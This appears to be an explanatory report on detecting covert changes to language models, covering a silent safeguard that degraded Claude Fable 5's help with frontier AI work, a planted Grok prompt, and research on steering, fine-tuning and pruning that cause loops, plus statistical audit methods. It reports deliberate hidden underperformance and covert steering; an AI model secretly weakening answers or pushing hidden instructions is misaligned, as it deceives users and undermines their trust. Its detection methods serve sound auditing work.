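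Fable 5 had visible safeguards for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. When one of these detected a sensitive request, Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user received a notice. Anthropic treated requests about developing frontier language models differently. According to the original section 1.5, reproduced in *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), Fable 5 would still answer them, but less effectively and without the user knowing.

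Anthropic named three methods: prompt modification, steering vectors and parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT). The original description joins them with "or", so it's unclear whether Anthropic used all three. Anthropic published no example of a modified prompt, so outsiders don't know whether it would have added an instruction, rewritten the request or done something else.

The targets included work on pretraining pipelines (the systems that prepare and run a model's first stage of training), software for training across many machines, and the design of AI chips. Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguard would have affected at least 30% of their requests. Companies that develop AI probably send much more than average, so the real share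 was probably lower, but still far higher than 0.03%. Someone asking about holidays or history had little reason to suspect this safeguard.

Anthropic expected the interventions to make Claude less useful for developing frontier models but otherwise to have "minimal behavioral impact", with Claude still responding helpfully. If so, we should expect functional errors, such as a weaker design or a missed bug.

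### Anthropic's reasons and the critics' case

Anthropic worried that Fable 5 could help other developers build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards. It cited recent models' growing ability to speed up their own development, though it was uncertain how severe the risk was. Its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models. It argued that enforcing this rule through software would avoid helping the developers most willing to break it.

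These reasons for limiting the model don't explain why the limit had to be secret. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* suggests that secrecy might make the safeguard harder to defeat. Some automated attacks try many versions of a prompt and use each visible refusal to improve the next attempt. A slightly worse answer gives the attacker much less information. But the same argument would apply to cyberattacks, and the essay calls it puzzling that Anthropic had chosen a visible safeguard there.

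Jonathon Ready, the developer whose blog post Willison had shared, objected that users could no longer tell whether a bad answer meant that the model was confused, the problem had no solution, or a hidden policy had taken effect. Ready trained small search and recommendation models for a travel application. He argued that many ordinary companies now do work once done by AI laboratories, and so could not be sure whether Anthropic's policy applied to them.

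Secrecy would also have made mistakes harder to correct. Users can complain when a visible safeguard blocks a harmless request, and *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* credits such complaints with improving Anthropic's earlier classifiers. With a silent safeguard, users wouldn't know they had anything to report. The essay also raises concerns that the safeguard could expand without outsiders noticing, and that it would discourage safety researchers, whose work often resembles frontier development.

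Other critics questioned the policy's purpose. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast.ai, argued that it would advance the frontier and concentrate power, because Anthropic would still use its best model for frontier research while holding others back (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, called the silent degradation "shockingly hostile" in a post quoted by Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work*. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, an essay on the system card, defends Anthropic's wish to keep competitors from using the model for such research but calls hiding the restriction a serious mistake.

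Willison believed this was the first time Anthropic had announced silent interventions of this kind. The announcement was easy to miss because the launch blog post listed only the three visible safeguards.

### The reversal

Anthropic changed its approach on June 10, one day after the release. A spokesperson apologised and told Goldman that the company had "made the wrong tradeoff". The restriction remained, but Fortune (2026) reported that flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8.

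According to the revised system card, dated June 11, Claude's applications show users a notice of which model answered. The API blocks the request by default and returns a reason, but developers can choose to have another model answer instead. Anyone investigating an API failure after this change should therefore check the returned reason before suspecting a secret edit.

Anthropic warned that visible safeguards might catch more harmless requests while it was improving them. A commenter on *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* described being moved to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a machine learning paper. The answers were so good that the commenter would have missed the switch without the notice. This is one person's experience, but it shows how hard it can be to detect a hidden change from a single answer's quality, even when the provider has replaced the entire model.

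### Prototypes that caused repeated reasoning failures

The system card's section on model welfare contains the best evidence that a hidden change can cause something close to a loop. Anthropic disclosed there that early prototypes of the safeguard caused "repeated reasoning failures" in Mythos 5, the version of the model without Fable's extra restrictions. It compared these failures to "answer thrashing", a problem it had described in an earlier model. The name suggests that the model switches back and forth between answers, which would be similar to a self-correction loop.

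Anthropic didn't say whether these prototypes used prompt modification, steering vectors, fine-tuning or a combination, and it published no examples or failure rates. The prototypes are therefore evidence that an attempt to weaken a model can disrupt its reasoning, but not that a prompt edit caused the disruption.

The failures coincided with what Anthropic called apparent distress, so the company monitored the model's output and activations for signs of distress during development. The launched version showed no increase in these signs compared with the model without the safeguard. This is only indirect evidence that Anthropic had fixed the reasoning failures, because the company reported a measure of distress and not how often the model looped. A released safeguard is still less likely than an experimental one to produce obvious nonsense, because developers can find and fix repeated failures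 in testing.

### Three changes to Claude Code

The product changes to which Anthropic traced the Claude Code complaints of spring 2026 were three separate ones, and only one of them added text to the prompt:

| Change | Effect | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium | Claude seemed less intelligent | March 4 to April 7 |
| Deleted earlier reasoning too often | Claude became forgetful and repetitive and made odd choices of tools | March 26 to April 10 |
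| Added an instruction to write less | Coding quality fell | April 16 to April 20 |

The first change was only partly hidden. A message in the product explained it, and users could choose a different effort level, though most kept the default.

The repetition came from the second change. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the context as a record of why it edited a file or ran a command. Anthropic meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made the software delete it again on every later turn, leaving only the most recent block. The model could then continue a task without the reasons for its earlier actions, and might repeat those actions.

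This changed the prompt in the broad sense that it altered the text the model received, but it removed text instead of adding an instruction. Users described repetition spread over a working session, and the postmortem does not describe verbatim loops inside single answers.

The third change was a conventional prompt edit. It told the model to write no more than 25 words between tool uses and no more than 100 words in a final response, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic had found no problem in several weeks of internal tests. It later removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic also noted that the instruction caused harm in combination with other prompt changes, so its effect alone may have been different.

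An outsider would have struggled to detect a drop this small. If the instruction lowered the success rate from 80% to 77%, an investigator would need to run about 2,900 tasks with each version of the prompt to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. They could not tell from a few disappointing answers whether such a change had occurred.

The API was unaffected, so a developer who suspected Claude Code's hidden instructions could have run the same tasks through the API with a simpler prompt. Better results there would have suggested that the problem was in Claude Code rather than the model. They wouldn't have shown that the length instruction was the cause, because Claude Code also supplies tools and manages the context.

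The timing of a complaint is not enough to connect it with one of these changes. During the same period, a user of another coding tool, Cursor, reported in the post *"are" you chewing my tokens?* that Opus 4.6 had written about 1,000 tokens of the word "are" in its reasoning. The user did not know what triggered it, and a reply called it a known issue. This was a verbatim loop, but it occurred outside Claude Code, and none of the three documented changes clearly explains it.

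### The unauthorised edit to Grok

The edit to Grok's system prompt in May 2025 is closer to what Finlayson suspected, because it concerned a political subject. On May 14, Grok's account on X began answering unrelated questions, including some about baseball, with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. The next day, xAI announced that someone had changed the account's prompt without authorisation, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts and tighten its checks on changes to them.

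The replies were readable, but they looked wrong because the same subject kept appearing where nobody had asked about it. This suggests that checking whether a subject appears in answers to unrelated questions is a better test for a hidden political instruction than looking for a loop. Finlayson had asked about the South China Sea, so a mention of freedom of navigation was not surprising in itself. If the subject had also appeared in Perplexity's answers about cooking or football, a hidden instruction would have been a much stronger explanation.

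### Symptoms of the documented changes

| Hidden change | Main symptom | Did it cause loops? |
|---|---|---|
| Grok's edited prompt | An unrelated political subject in fluent replies | None described |
| Claude Code's length instruction | Slightly worse coding | None described |
| Claude Code's deleted reasoning | Forgetfulness and repetition during a session | No verbatim loops described |
| Claude Fable 5's safeguard at launch | Weaker help with frontier AI development, by design | None described |
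| Prototypes of that safeguard | Repeated reasoning failures | Possibly something similar, by an unstated method |

Neither the instruction added to Grok nor the one added to Claude Code is known to have caused a loop, so a loop on its own is weak evidence of a hidden instruction. But this set of cases is small and includes only changes that companies disclosed. A company might describe a loop caused by a faulty prompt edit simply as a bug.

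Someone running an open-weight model could provide better evidence by testing the same user messages with several system prompts: a neutral one, one with a repeated reminder, one with contradictory requirements and one that asks for deliberately weaker answers. The experiment would also need harmless prompts of the same lengths, because almost any change to the context can lead the model to a different answer. If only the contradictory prompt raised the loop rate, for example, the contradiction would be a likely cause. If the harmless prompts raised it just as much, the content of the instructions would matter less than the fact that the context had changed.

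### Checking a prompt that the provider controls

A user of a closed model can't run that experiment on the provider's real prompt, but can check whether the visible text is enough to cause the failure by sending the same message in a new conversation with memory and personal instructions turned off. A developer can also send it through the API, first with no system prompt and then with a short one describing a chat with a user. If the loop appears every time, the application's hidden instructions aren't necessary for it. The provider could still be adding text to API requests, as Willison found when GPT-5 gave the current date.

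A developer may be able to detect such additions by comparing token counts. The developer can prepare two messages with the same number of tokens, one on the suspected subject and one on something harmless. If the service consistently reports more input tokens for the first, it is probably adding text to that message. Equal counts prove little, because a provider could leave hidden text out of the count or replace one passage with another of the same length.

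Asking the model what it received is much less reliable. When users asked Claude to explain its replies to "see the below", it insisted that they had written the text themselves. An investigator can test an apparent hidden prompt by repeating the request in several new conversations. Real instructions should come back in nearly the same words each time, although memorised text can too. Invented text is more likely to vary. The blogger's tests, for example, produced several stories called "The Cartographer's Confession", no two of them identical.

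## Checking whether altered activations or weights could be the cause

A provider can also change a model's behaviour without changing the text it reads. Anthropic's planned safeguard in Claude Fable 5 could have done this with steering vectors, which alter the activations, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT), which alters the weights. In experiments, strong changes of both kinds have caused loops, while weaker ones have mostly left the output readable.

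### How a steering vector works

Suppose a developer wants a model to write more cheerfully. The developer collects pairs of texts that differ mainly in mood, runs them through the model and records the activations at one layer. The steering vector s is the average difference within the pairs:

s = (1/N) Σ_i [a(x_i⁺) − a(x_i⁻)]

N is the number of pairs, and a(x_i⁺) and a(x_i⁻) are the activations at the last token of the cheerful and the gloomy text in pair i. While the model writes, the software adds the vector at the same layer:

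new activations = old activations + λs

The number λ sets the strength, and a negative value makes the text gloomier. Researchers call this method contrastive activation addition.

In the first formula, an addition at a strength of 1 would turn the average gloomy activation into the average cheerful one. At a strength of 5, it would overshoot the cheerful average by four times the distance between the two averages. Later layers learned to process activations that real text produces, so they may handle such extreme values badly.

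A large addition can also shrink the original content of the activations, because most models rescale activations to a standard size before each layer uses them. In a made-up example where the activations have length 10 and the steering vector has length 5 at a right angle to them, the original content keeps 89% of its size at a strength of 1 and 37% at a strength of 5. The model then has a much weaker record of the question and of its answer so far.

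*Beyond Multiple Choice* (Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian, 2026) suggests that strong steering ruins text because it pushes activations out of range, though the paper did not test this directly. Repetition may come from adding the same vector at every token. A vector that favours the word "wonderful" still favours it just after the model has written it, and self-reinforcement can then sustain the loop.

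### How strong the steering has to be

Braun and colleagues used steering vectors to control the topic, sentiment, readability or toxicity of summaries written by 13 models with 0.6 billion to 70 billion weights. The models summarised chat messages, news articles and scientific papers. Steering strengths above 2 in either direction consistently led to repetition and invented facts.

The table shows results for one set of summaries, apparently steered for readability. GPT-5 mini rated fluency and faithfulness from 0 to 1.

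| Strength | Fluency | Faithfulness to the source | Two-word sequences that repeat earlier ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 58% |
| −2 | 0.38 | 0.68 | 40% |
| −1 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 14% |
| 0 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 7% |
| 1 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 16% |
| 1.5 | 0.69 | 0.84 | 30% |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.69 | 47% |
| 5 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 56% |

The last column includes ordinary reuse of phrases, so it is not a loop rate. Fluency barely changed up to a strength of 1, then fell by half between 1 and 2.

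In the summaries, the models usually invented facts that suited the vector before the text collapsed. In a manual check of 25 news summaries per setting, Llama 3.2 1B contradicted the article in 4 without steering and in 9 or 10 when steered for sentiment at a strength of 1.5 in either direction. For Llama 3.1 8B, the number rose from 1 to 3 or 4. These samples are small, but they show factual errors appearing before the collapse.

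In the second stage, the models repeated words associated with the vector. When Llama 3.2 1B summarised an article about energy bills with a toxicity vector at a strength of 5, it repeated one swear word. At −5, it mostly wrote "and", with an occasional "thoughtful" or "warm". The words in a loop can therefore be a clue to the direction of the steering. Toxicity steering ruined the text at lower strengths than sentiment steering did, perhaps because it worked against the models' safety training.

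*Generation Collapse in Contrastive Activation Addition Steering*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, tested seven behaviours relevant to AI alignment in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and identified conditions in which the output collapsed abruptly. Some behaviours and directions were more vulnerable than others, so strength is not the only factor. A strength that is safe when pushing a model toward a behaviour may break the text when pushing it away.

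The study divides the failures into repetition collapse and truncation collapse. *Agent MechSuits* (2026), a paper on steering agents, uses similar categories. It counts output as a repetition loop when the agent repeats nearly the same phrase at least three times, and as a truncation when the output breaks off mid-sentence and the agent never recovers. A truncated answer can look as if it hit the token limit, but the reported stop reason should show whether it did.

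In the ICML study, steering only the early tokens reduced collapse and kept the intended effect, probably because the model continues in the style of its opening without further steering. A normal-looking second half therefore doesn't rule out steering in the first half.

### When steered text stays readable

Moderate steering can change what a model writes without making it incoherent. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested 29 features in Claude 3 Sonnet, mostly related to social bias and politics. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was highest at steering factors between −5 and 5 and fell sharply beyond that range, sometimes until the model was unusable. (These factors are on a different scale from the strengths in the table above.)

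Even within the safe range, steering had side effects. Strengthening a feature linked to awareness of gender bias raised the model's gender bias score by 10% and its age bias score by 13%. A user would see a normal answer with a different slant. Multiple-choice tests can't detect loops, but Anthropic saw a similar pattern when it read the model's written answers.

A model can also recover partway through an answer while the steering continues. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain everyday subjects while steering them toward unrelated ones. They set the steering strength so that a model's first attempt would score about 30 out of 100. Llama 3.3 70B openly started again and improved in 3.8% of its answers. The four smaller models did so in less than 1% of theirs.

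In one case, steering pushed the model towards body positions while it answered a question about probability. The model began with standing, sitting and lying down, wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and then explained probability. A judge model scored the first attempt at 0 and the second at 75, although the second still contained a stray reference to Snell's law, which describes how light bends.

Recovery was most common slightly below the calibrated strength. Stronger steering led to repetition instead. McKenzie and colleagues used a repetition penalty, so this steering would probably cause loops more often without one.

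An explicit restart is only a weak sign of steering. None of the 7,892 unsteered answers in a control test contained one, but those answers had not gone off topic. When the researchers gave the unsteered 70B model an off-topic opening, it corrected itself 7–13.5% of the time. An unexplained change of subject is a more useful clue, though a mistake in assembling the prompt could also cause one.

### How fine-tuning can create a loop

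A common form of PEFT is LoRA, or low-rank adaptation. It leaves an original weight matrix W as it is and adds the product of two much smaller matrices:

W_new = W + BA

If W is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, it contains about 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 32, B and A together contain about 262,000, or 1.6% as many. This addition is called an adapter.

In *ECHO*, Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) showed that such training can make a model's text degenerate while its main test scores improve. They trained an adapter for Llama 2 7B to rank four responses to a driving situation. On 600 unseen sets, the model ranked the best response first 99.5% of the time. But when it had to write text, 96% of its outputs were degenerate, and almost all of them repeated the meaningless token "textt".

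Training had shifted the model's final activations by nearly the same amount at every position and for every prompt. This shift, which the researchers call the common-mode offset, acts like an unintended steering vector. It lowered the scores of good and bad responses almost equally. Training measured only the difference between those scores, so it did little to stop the offset from growing.

A constant offset in the final activations adds a nearly constant amount to each token's logit. A token takes over when

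g > m

where m is the original model's preference for its own top token over this one, and g is the advantage that the offset gives this token. Suppose "textt" starts 20 points behind. An offset worth 15 points leaves it less than 1% as likely as the top token. An offset worth 25 points makes it about 148 times as likely. The text can therefore look normal for most of the training and then collapse quickly.

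Li and colleagues confirmed the cause by adding the offset to the original model, which then collapsed on every test prompt. Random offsets of the same size did not cause this. A quarter of the offset was too little to make the token the top prediction, but half was enough. In the collapsed model, subtracting half of the offset's effect on the logits cut degenerate greedy outputs from 100% to 0% on 60 prompts.

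Similar collapses occurred in 14 of 17 base models, which had learned to predict text but not to follow instructions. They also occurred when the researchers trained all the weights instead of an adapter, so PEFT isn't the cause. The training objective mattered more. The next table compares several objectives on Llama 2 7B, using a general set of preferred and rejected answers. DPO and SimPO are two established preference-training methods. The second column shows the approximate gap each method targets between the two answers' log-probabilities per token.

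| Training | Target gap | Repetitive or nearly empty samples | Samples preferred to the original model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-token ranking | 42 | 99% | 25% |
| SimPO | 2.4 | 0.7% | 7% |
| SimPO on all weights, three times as long | 2.4 | 80% | 7% |
| DPO, three times as long | 0.3 | 1% | 66% |

The second row shows that fine-tuning can cause word salad as well as loops, so checking only for loops would miss some of the damage. SimPO rarely caused repetition at its usual length, but many outputs turned into strings of unrelated words, and the original model's samples won on about nine in ten prompts.

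A commercial provider would normally start from a model that already follows instructions, which seems safer. When the researchers applied SimPO to such a version of Llama 3 8B, they saw no collapse. With three times as much training, none of the samples were repetitive, but the answers got worse. The share preferred to the original model's answers fell from 63% to 34%.

Someone running an open model can test an adapter by switching it off and repeating the prompt with the same settings. If all the weights have changed, they need the original model for comparison and can try subtracting the average shift between the two models, as in *ECHO*.

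### Why pruned models loop more

*FOCUS & RePAIR* compared an ordinary Llama model with pruned versions, which had fewer weights and had been trained further to restore their abilities. Each model continued Wikipedia passages for 200 tokens.

| Model | Repetitive outputs with sampling | Repetitive outputs with greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 5.9% | 26.6% |
| Pruned by width (parts of layers removed) | 12.4% | 63.1% |
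| Pruned by depth (whole blocks of layers removed) | 15.4% | 63.7% |

The rates for the unpruned model are the starting rates from the paper's two-token experiment. The pruned models also had extra training, so the comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of pruning.

The paper separates the risk of entering a loop from the risk of staying in it:

chance of a long loop ≤ R × ρ^ℓ

R is the chance of entering a loop, ρ is the highest chance of remaining in it at any step, and ℓ is the number of steps needed for the repetition to dominate the text. Pruning can raise ρ by weakening alternatives that were nearly as likely as the loop's next token. Suppose that, among the tokens kept by top-p sampling, the one that continues the loop has a probability of 0.5 and those that leave it have a combined probability of 0.4. The chance of staying in the loop is then 0.5 / 0.9, or 56%. If pruning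 changes these probabilities to 0.8 and 0.1, the chance of staying rises to 89%. The chance of staying for ten such steps in a row rises from 0.3% to 31%.

Pruning a reasoning model often damages its ability to finish more than its ability to find the answer. *To Reason but Not to Stop* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested R1-Distill-Qwen 7B on mathematics problems that the unpruned model had solved. Pruning 60% of the weights instead of 50% raised the share of answers that never finished from 3.8% to 16.8%, while the share that finished but were wrong rose only from 4.5% to 5.4%.

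With 60% of the weights removed, about 41% of the unfinished answers already contained the correct result, typically 13% of the way through. When the researchers fed this model the original model's reasoning, it could still detect where to stop, giving the token that ends the reasoning a probability above 92% at the right point. With 70% of the weights removed, that probability fell to about 4%.

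Nguyen and colleagues also had the models continue partly finished answers to AIME problems. A repetitive paragraph led to another one 2.9% of the time in the unpruned model and 30.7% of the time with 70% of the weights removed. The chance of moving from a new idea into repetition rose less, from 2.6% to 8.5%.

The researchers then used steering to try to stop loops. While the model was running, they added the difference between activations from answers that finished and activations from answers that looped. This reduced repetition and improved accuracy across six models. Steering can therefore stop loops as well as start them, and so can the weight edits in Gemma 4.

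*Exploring the Limits of Pruning* (2026) distinguishes loops that follow a complete answer from loops that interrupt the reasoning. Stopping generation after the final answer fixes the first kind but can't supply the missing reasoning in the second. Loops that interrupt the reasoning became especially common as the researchers pruned more heavily.

The amount pruned does not reliably predict repetition by itself. *Batch-wise Adaptive Pruning* (2026) compared its own method with TEAL on four reasoning models, both at a 50% target. TEAL produced degenerate repetition in 96.4–99.2% of answers, compared with 2.2–7.4% for the paper's method. The type of compression also matters. In *Reasoning Again with a Quarter of the Experts* (2026), removing experts caused reasoning loops, but quantizing the unpruned model from 4 bits to 2 added none on the same problems.

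### A model converted to bytes

Changing the units in which a model writes can also cause repetition. In *One Byte, One Token*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026) converted Qwen3.8-27B to write one byte at a time. They cut its vocabulary from 248,320 entries to 384 and trained it further, starting from its other existing weights.

After deployment, 46% of the model's answers contained repeated 8-grams (sequences of eight units), compared with 6% for a commercial model on the same questions. The rate was 4–6% under a stricter test for loops and repeated whole sentences, so the 46% figure is not the share of answers stuck in loops.

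Writing in bytes gives a model more chances to go wrong, because a common Chinese character takes three steps instead of one or fewer. Most of these steps are nearly certain, so greedy decoding is unlikely to leave a short cycle. An earlier test version reached the output limit without answering on 34 of 198 science questions, while the original model always answered. About half of these failures were byte-level loops, such as endless line breaks. The rest were self-correction loops, which the researchers attribute to a lack of training examples that end after very long reasoning.

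Presence and frequency penalties did not help. There are only 256 possible bytes, so all the common ones soon appear in the text. Zhang and colleagues explain that the penalties then lower all their scores together.

Ordinary tests would have missed much of the damage. With reasoning off, the converted model scored 93.6% on MATH-500, compared with 92.8% for the original. But in a small test of 22 languages, its translations looped or became word salad in 11, although it could still copy a sentence exactly in all 22. The researchers blame missing training data, because the extra training used only Chinese and English.

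In a later version, preference training to remove the repetition cut the share of bad outputs from 11.9% to 7.7%, but it also lowered accuracy on 300 school mathematics problems from 97.7% to 80.7%. Adding another training stage before preference training brought accuracy back to 92.7%. A further round reduced bad outputs to 0.2%, largely because the model had almost stopped reasoning before it answered.

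### What a deliberate change would probably look like

Alterations that cause loops tend to favour the same tokens at every step, weaken the alternatives to a loop, or make the model less likely to stop. An alteration that damages knowledge or skill without doing any of these should cause functional errors instead. For example, *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) found that removing certain layers from Qwen and Llama models sharply lowered their scores in mathematics and coding but left the quality of their text largely intact.

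The same method can weaken a model subtly or make its output collapse, depending on its strength. A provider that wanted to weaken a model secretly could therefore test several strengths and would probably choose one below the point of collapse. This is an inference from the experiments and from the provider's reasons to avoid obvious failures. No company has published the data needed to check it.

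The inference also depends on good testing. The strength at which text collapses varies between behaviours, directions and models, so a setting that is safe in one case may fail in another. When McKenzie and colleagues applied the same strength to every feature, some features produced gibberish while others had too little effect. A provider that tested only accuracy could also have approved the pruned Llama models, the driving adapter or the converted Qwen model. If a hidden change does cause a loop, the provider most likely tested too few long, freely written answers to the kind of request that failed.

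## Comparing outputs to tell a hidden change from an ordinary failure

A deliberately altered model, a faulty server and an unaltered model that happens to fail can all produce the same loop, so a single output rarely identifies its cause. Comparing two large groups of outputs can narrow down the cause, as long as the conditions that produced them differ in only one respect.

### The comparison procedure

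An investigator needs a complete copy of the failing request: the system prompt, all earlier messages, any files and tools, the exact model name, the settings, the time, and the service's request or session ID. For a coding agent, the copy should also include the project as it stood before the task, because the agent will have changed the files.

The investigator then repeats the unchanged request in new sessions, with memory turned off, to see how often it fails. Ten runs are enough to spot a failure that happens most of the time but not to rule out a rarer one, because ten clean runs are still compatible with a true failure rate of about 26%.

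After that, the investigator changes one thing and runs both versions. The runs should alternate, because the service may change from one week to the next. During Anthropic's misrouting bug, for example, a developer who tested one prompt in early August 2025 and another at the end of the month could easily have blamed the second prompt for errors the bug caused.

| What to change | If the failure rate changes | If it stays the same |
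|---|---|---|
| The access route, such as the company's API or a cloud platform | The routes differ in some way that matters, such as added text or the servers | The cause may be the weights, the visible prompt or a change that the company made everywhere |
| The model version | Something that differs between the versions matters | The cause is probably something they share |
| The subject of the task | The model or the provider handles this subject differently | A general fault or an ordinary weakness is more likely |

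Some companies offer dated model versions, whose weights should stay fixed. If a dated version does much worse than it did on the same tasks three months earlier, the company may have changed the serving system, the text it adds to users' prompts, or the weights themselves. This comparison requires the earlier answers, so it helps to run a small set of tasks regularly and save the results before anything goes wrong.

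Control tasks, which lie outside the suspected target, help distinguish a targeted change from a general one. Suppose users suspect a provider of weakening answers about AI research, and a trusted copy of the model fails 10% of both the AI research tasks and the controls. If the provider's service fails 25% of the AI research tasks and 11% of the controls, a targeted change is plausible. If it fails 25% of the AI research tasks and 24% of the controls, the service is worse overall.

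The control tasks should be as hard as the suspected tasks, because compressing a model can hurt its performance more on hard tasks than on easy ones. One way to match difficulty is to present the same task in two contexts, such as a program that multiplies large matrices as part of either a language model or a weather simulation, with only the names and comments changed. Difficulty would be unlikely to explain a large difference in output quality between the two versions.

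The person who grades the answers shouldn't know which version produced them. Someone else can remove the labels and shuffle the files. This matters more for functional errors than for verbatim loops, because a program can count loops, but a grader who expects sabotage may read an ordinary mistake as deliberate. The same applies when the grader is another language model.

### Why identical requests give different answers

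Commercial services often answer the same request differently even at a temperature of zero, which usually turns on greedy decoding and so should give the same answer every time. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) traces most of this variation to the number of other requests the server is handling at the same time.

Computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add them can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010.

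A GPU adds up long lists of numbers for every token. When the server is busy, the software can give each sum to one GPU core. When there are few requests, it may split a sum across several cores to keep them all working, then combine the partial results. This changes the order of the additions and sometimes the total. The calculation itself is repeatable. When Thinking Machines Lab repeatedly multiplied the same two matrices, every result matched exactly. But the order of the additions can depend on how many other people are using the service, which a user can't control.

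These tiny differences matter only when two tokens are almost equally likely. Once a different token is chosen, the rest of the answer can change too. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a forum summary with the same title as the original post, reports that 1,000 runs at a temperature of zero gave 80 different answers. According to the blog post *the hidden math bug that makes ai unpredictable*, the model was Qwen3-235B and its answers were identical for the first 102 tokens.

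A loop that begins at such a near-tie can therefore appear in some greedy runs and not in others, even when nobody has changed anything. The effect can be large in reasoning models, which write long answers. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that under greedy decoding, R1-Distill-Qwen 7B's accuracy varied by up to 9% and its answer length by up to 9,000 tokens, depending on the type and number of GPUs and the batch size. The same model often looped under greedy decoding in tests by Pipis and colleagues, so loops may well account for some of the extra length.

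People who run their own server can remove this variation with batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order however many requests arrive. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers in the Thinking Machines test were the same, but one test slowed from 26 seconds to 42, or by about 61.5%. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34.35% for SGLang's version. That version also lets the user set a seed, a number that fixes the random draws, so that even sampled answers repeat exactly.

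On a server that always gives the same output for the same input, a single different token means that the prompt or the weights have changed, provided the hardware, software and settings are the same. Users of a closed service generally have no guarantee that these conditions hold, so they have to compare failure rates.

### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose a clean model loops in 2% of its answers and the investigator wants to know whether a suspect service loops in 10%. The usual standard is a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none, and an 80% chance (called the power) of finding the difference if it exists. The approximate number of runs for each version is

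n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, and 7.85 comes from the chosen risk and power. Here the formula gives 7.85 × 0.1096 / 0.0064, or 134. A slightly more exact version gives 137, so 140 runs per version is a reasonable target. The investigator should expect about 3 loops from the clean model and 14 from the other.

| Rate in the first version | Rate in the second version | Runs needed for each |
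|---|---|---|
| 2% | 30% | About 25 |
| 2% | 10% | About 140 |
| 10% | 15% | About 690 |
| 2% | 4% | About 1,140 |

Comparisons with few runs are easy to misread. If each version is run ten times, the one that loops 10% of the time has a 35% chance of never looping, while the one that loops 2% of the time has an 18% chance of looping at least once.

Running one prompt 140 times measures the loop rate for that prompt only. To learn about a kind of task, the investigator should spread the runs over many prompts and use the same ones for both versions. Choosing the main comparison in advance also helps, because someone who tries 20 unrelated comparisons, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, has a 64% chance of getting at least one false alarm when the service hasn't changed.

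### How likely it is that one failure came from a hidden change

The probability that a hidden change caused a failure depends on how common the change is, as well as on how often it makes requests fail. If a provider alters a share s of requests, a is the failure rate of altered requests and b is the failure rate of ordinary ones, then

P(altered, given a failure) = s × a / [s × a + (1 − s) × b]

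Anthropic estimated that its original, hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5 would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Suppose, for illustration, that every altered request fails and that 5% of ordinary requests fail too. Out of a million requests, 300 altered ones and about 50,000 ordinary ones would fail, so only about 0.6% of failures would involve an alteration.

The probability that a failure followed an alteration is much higher for someone whose work is a likely target. If 30% of that person's requests are altered, then out of 1,000 requests, 300 fail after an alteration and 35 fail without one, so the probability is about 90%.

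Both calculations assume that an alteration always causes a failure. The next table changes only that assumption, keeping the share of altered requests at 30% and the ordinary failure rate at 5%. All the numbers are invented.

| Altered requests that loop | Chance that a loop came from an altered request |
|---|---|
| 100% | 90% |
| 10% | 46% |
| 5% | 30% |
| 1% | 8% |

In the third row, altered and ordinary requests loop equally often, so seeing a loop leaves the probability of an alteration at its starting value of 30%. In the last row, the provider has chosen an alteration that rarely causes loops, so seeing a loop lowers that probability. A provider that wants to stay unnoticed would avoid changes that cause loops, so the lower rows probably describe a deliberate hidden change better than the first row does.

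Failures on the same prompt often share an ordinary cause, so each further failure may not be new evidence of a hidden change. For instance, the unaltered Gemma 4 E2B looped on the constellations prompt almost every time. Failures on different prompts within the suspected subject, together with normal results on the controls, are much stronger evidence.

### Tests for a changed model behind an API

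Researchers have developed related tests that check whether an API is running the model it advertises. These tests look for any difference in what the model tends to write, so they can detect a change to the model that never causes a loop.

*Model equality testing* compares a sample of answers from the API with answers from a trusted copy of the model. The investigator sends both the same prompts and scores how similar each pair of answers is, for example by the share of positions that hold the same character. One common measure of the difference is

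D = average similarity within the API's answers + average similarity within the copy's answers − 2 × average similarity between the two groups

If both groups come from the same model with the same settings, D should be close to zero. To find out how large D can get by chance, a program shuffles the answers between the groups many times and recalculates D each time. If only 10 of 1,000 shuffles give a value at least as large as the original, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

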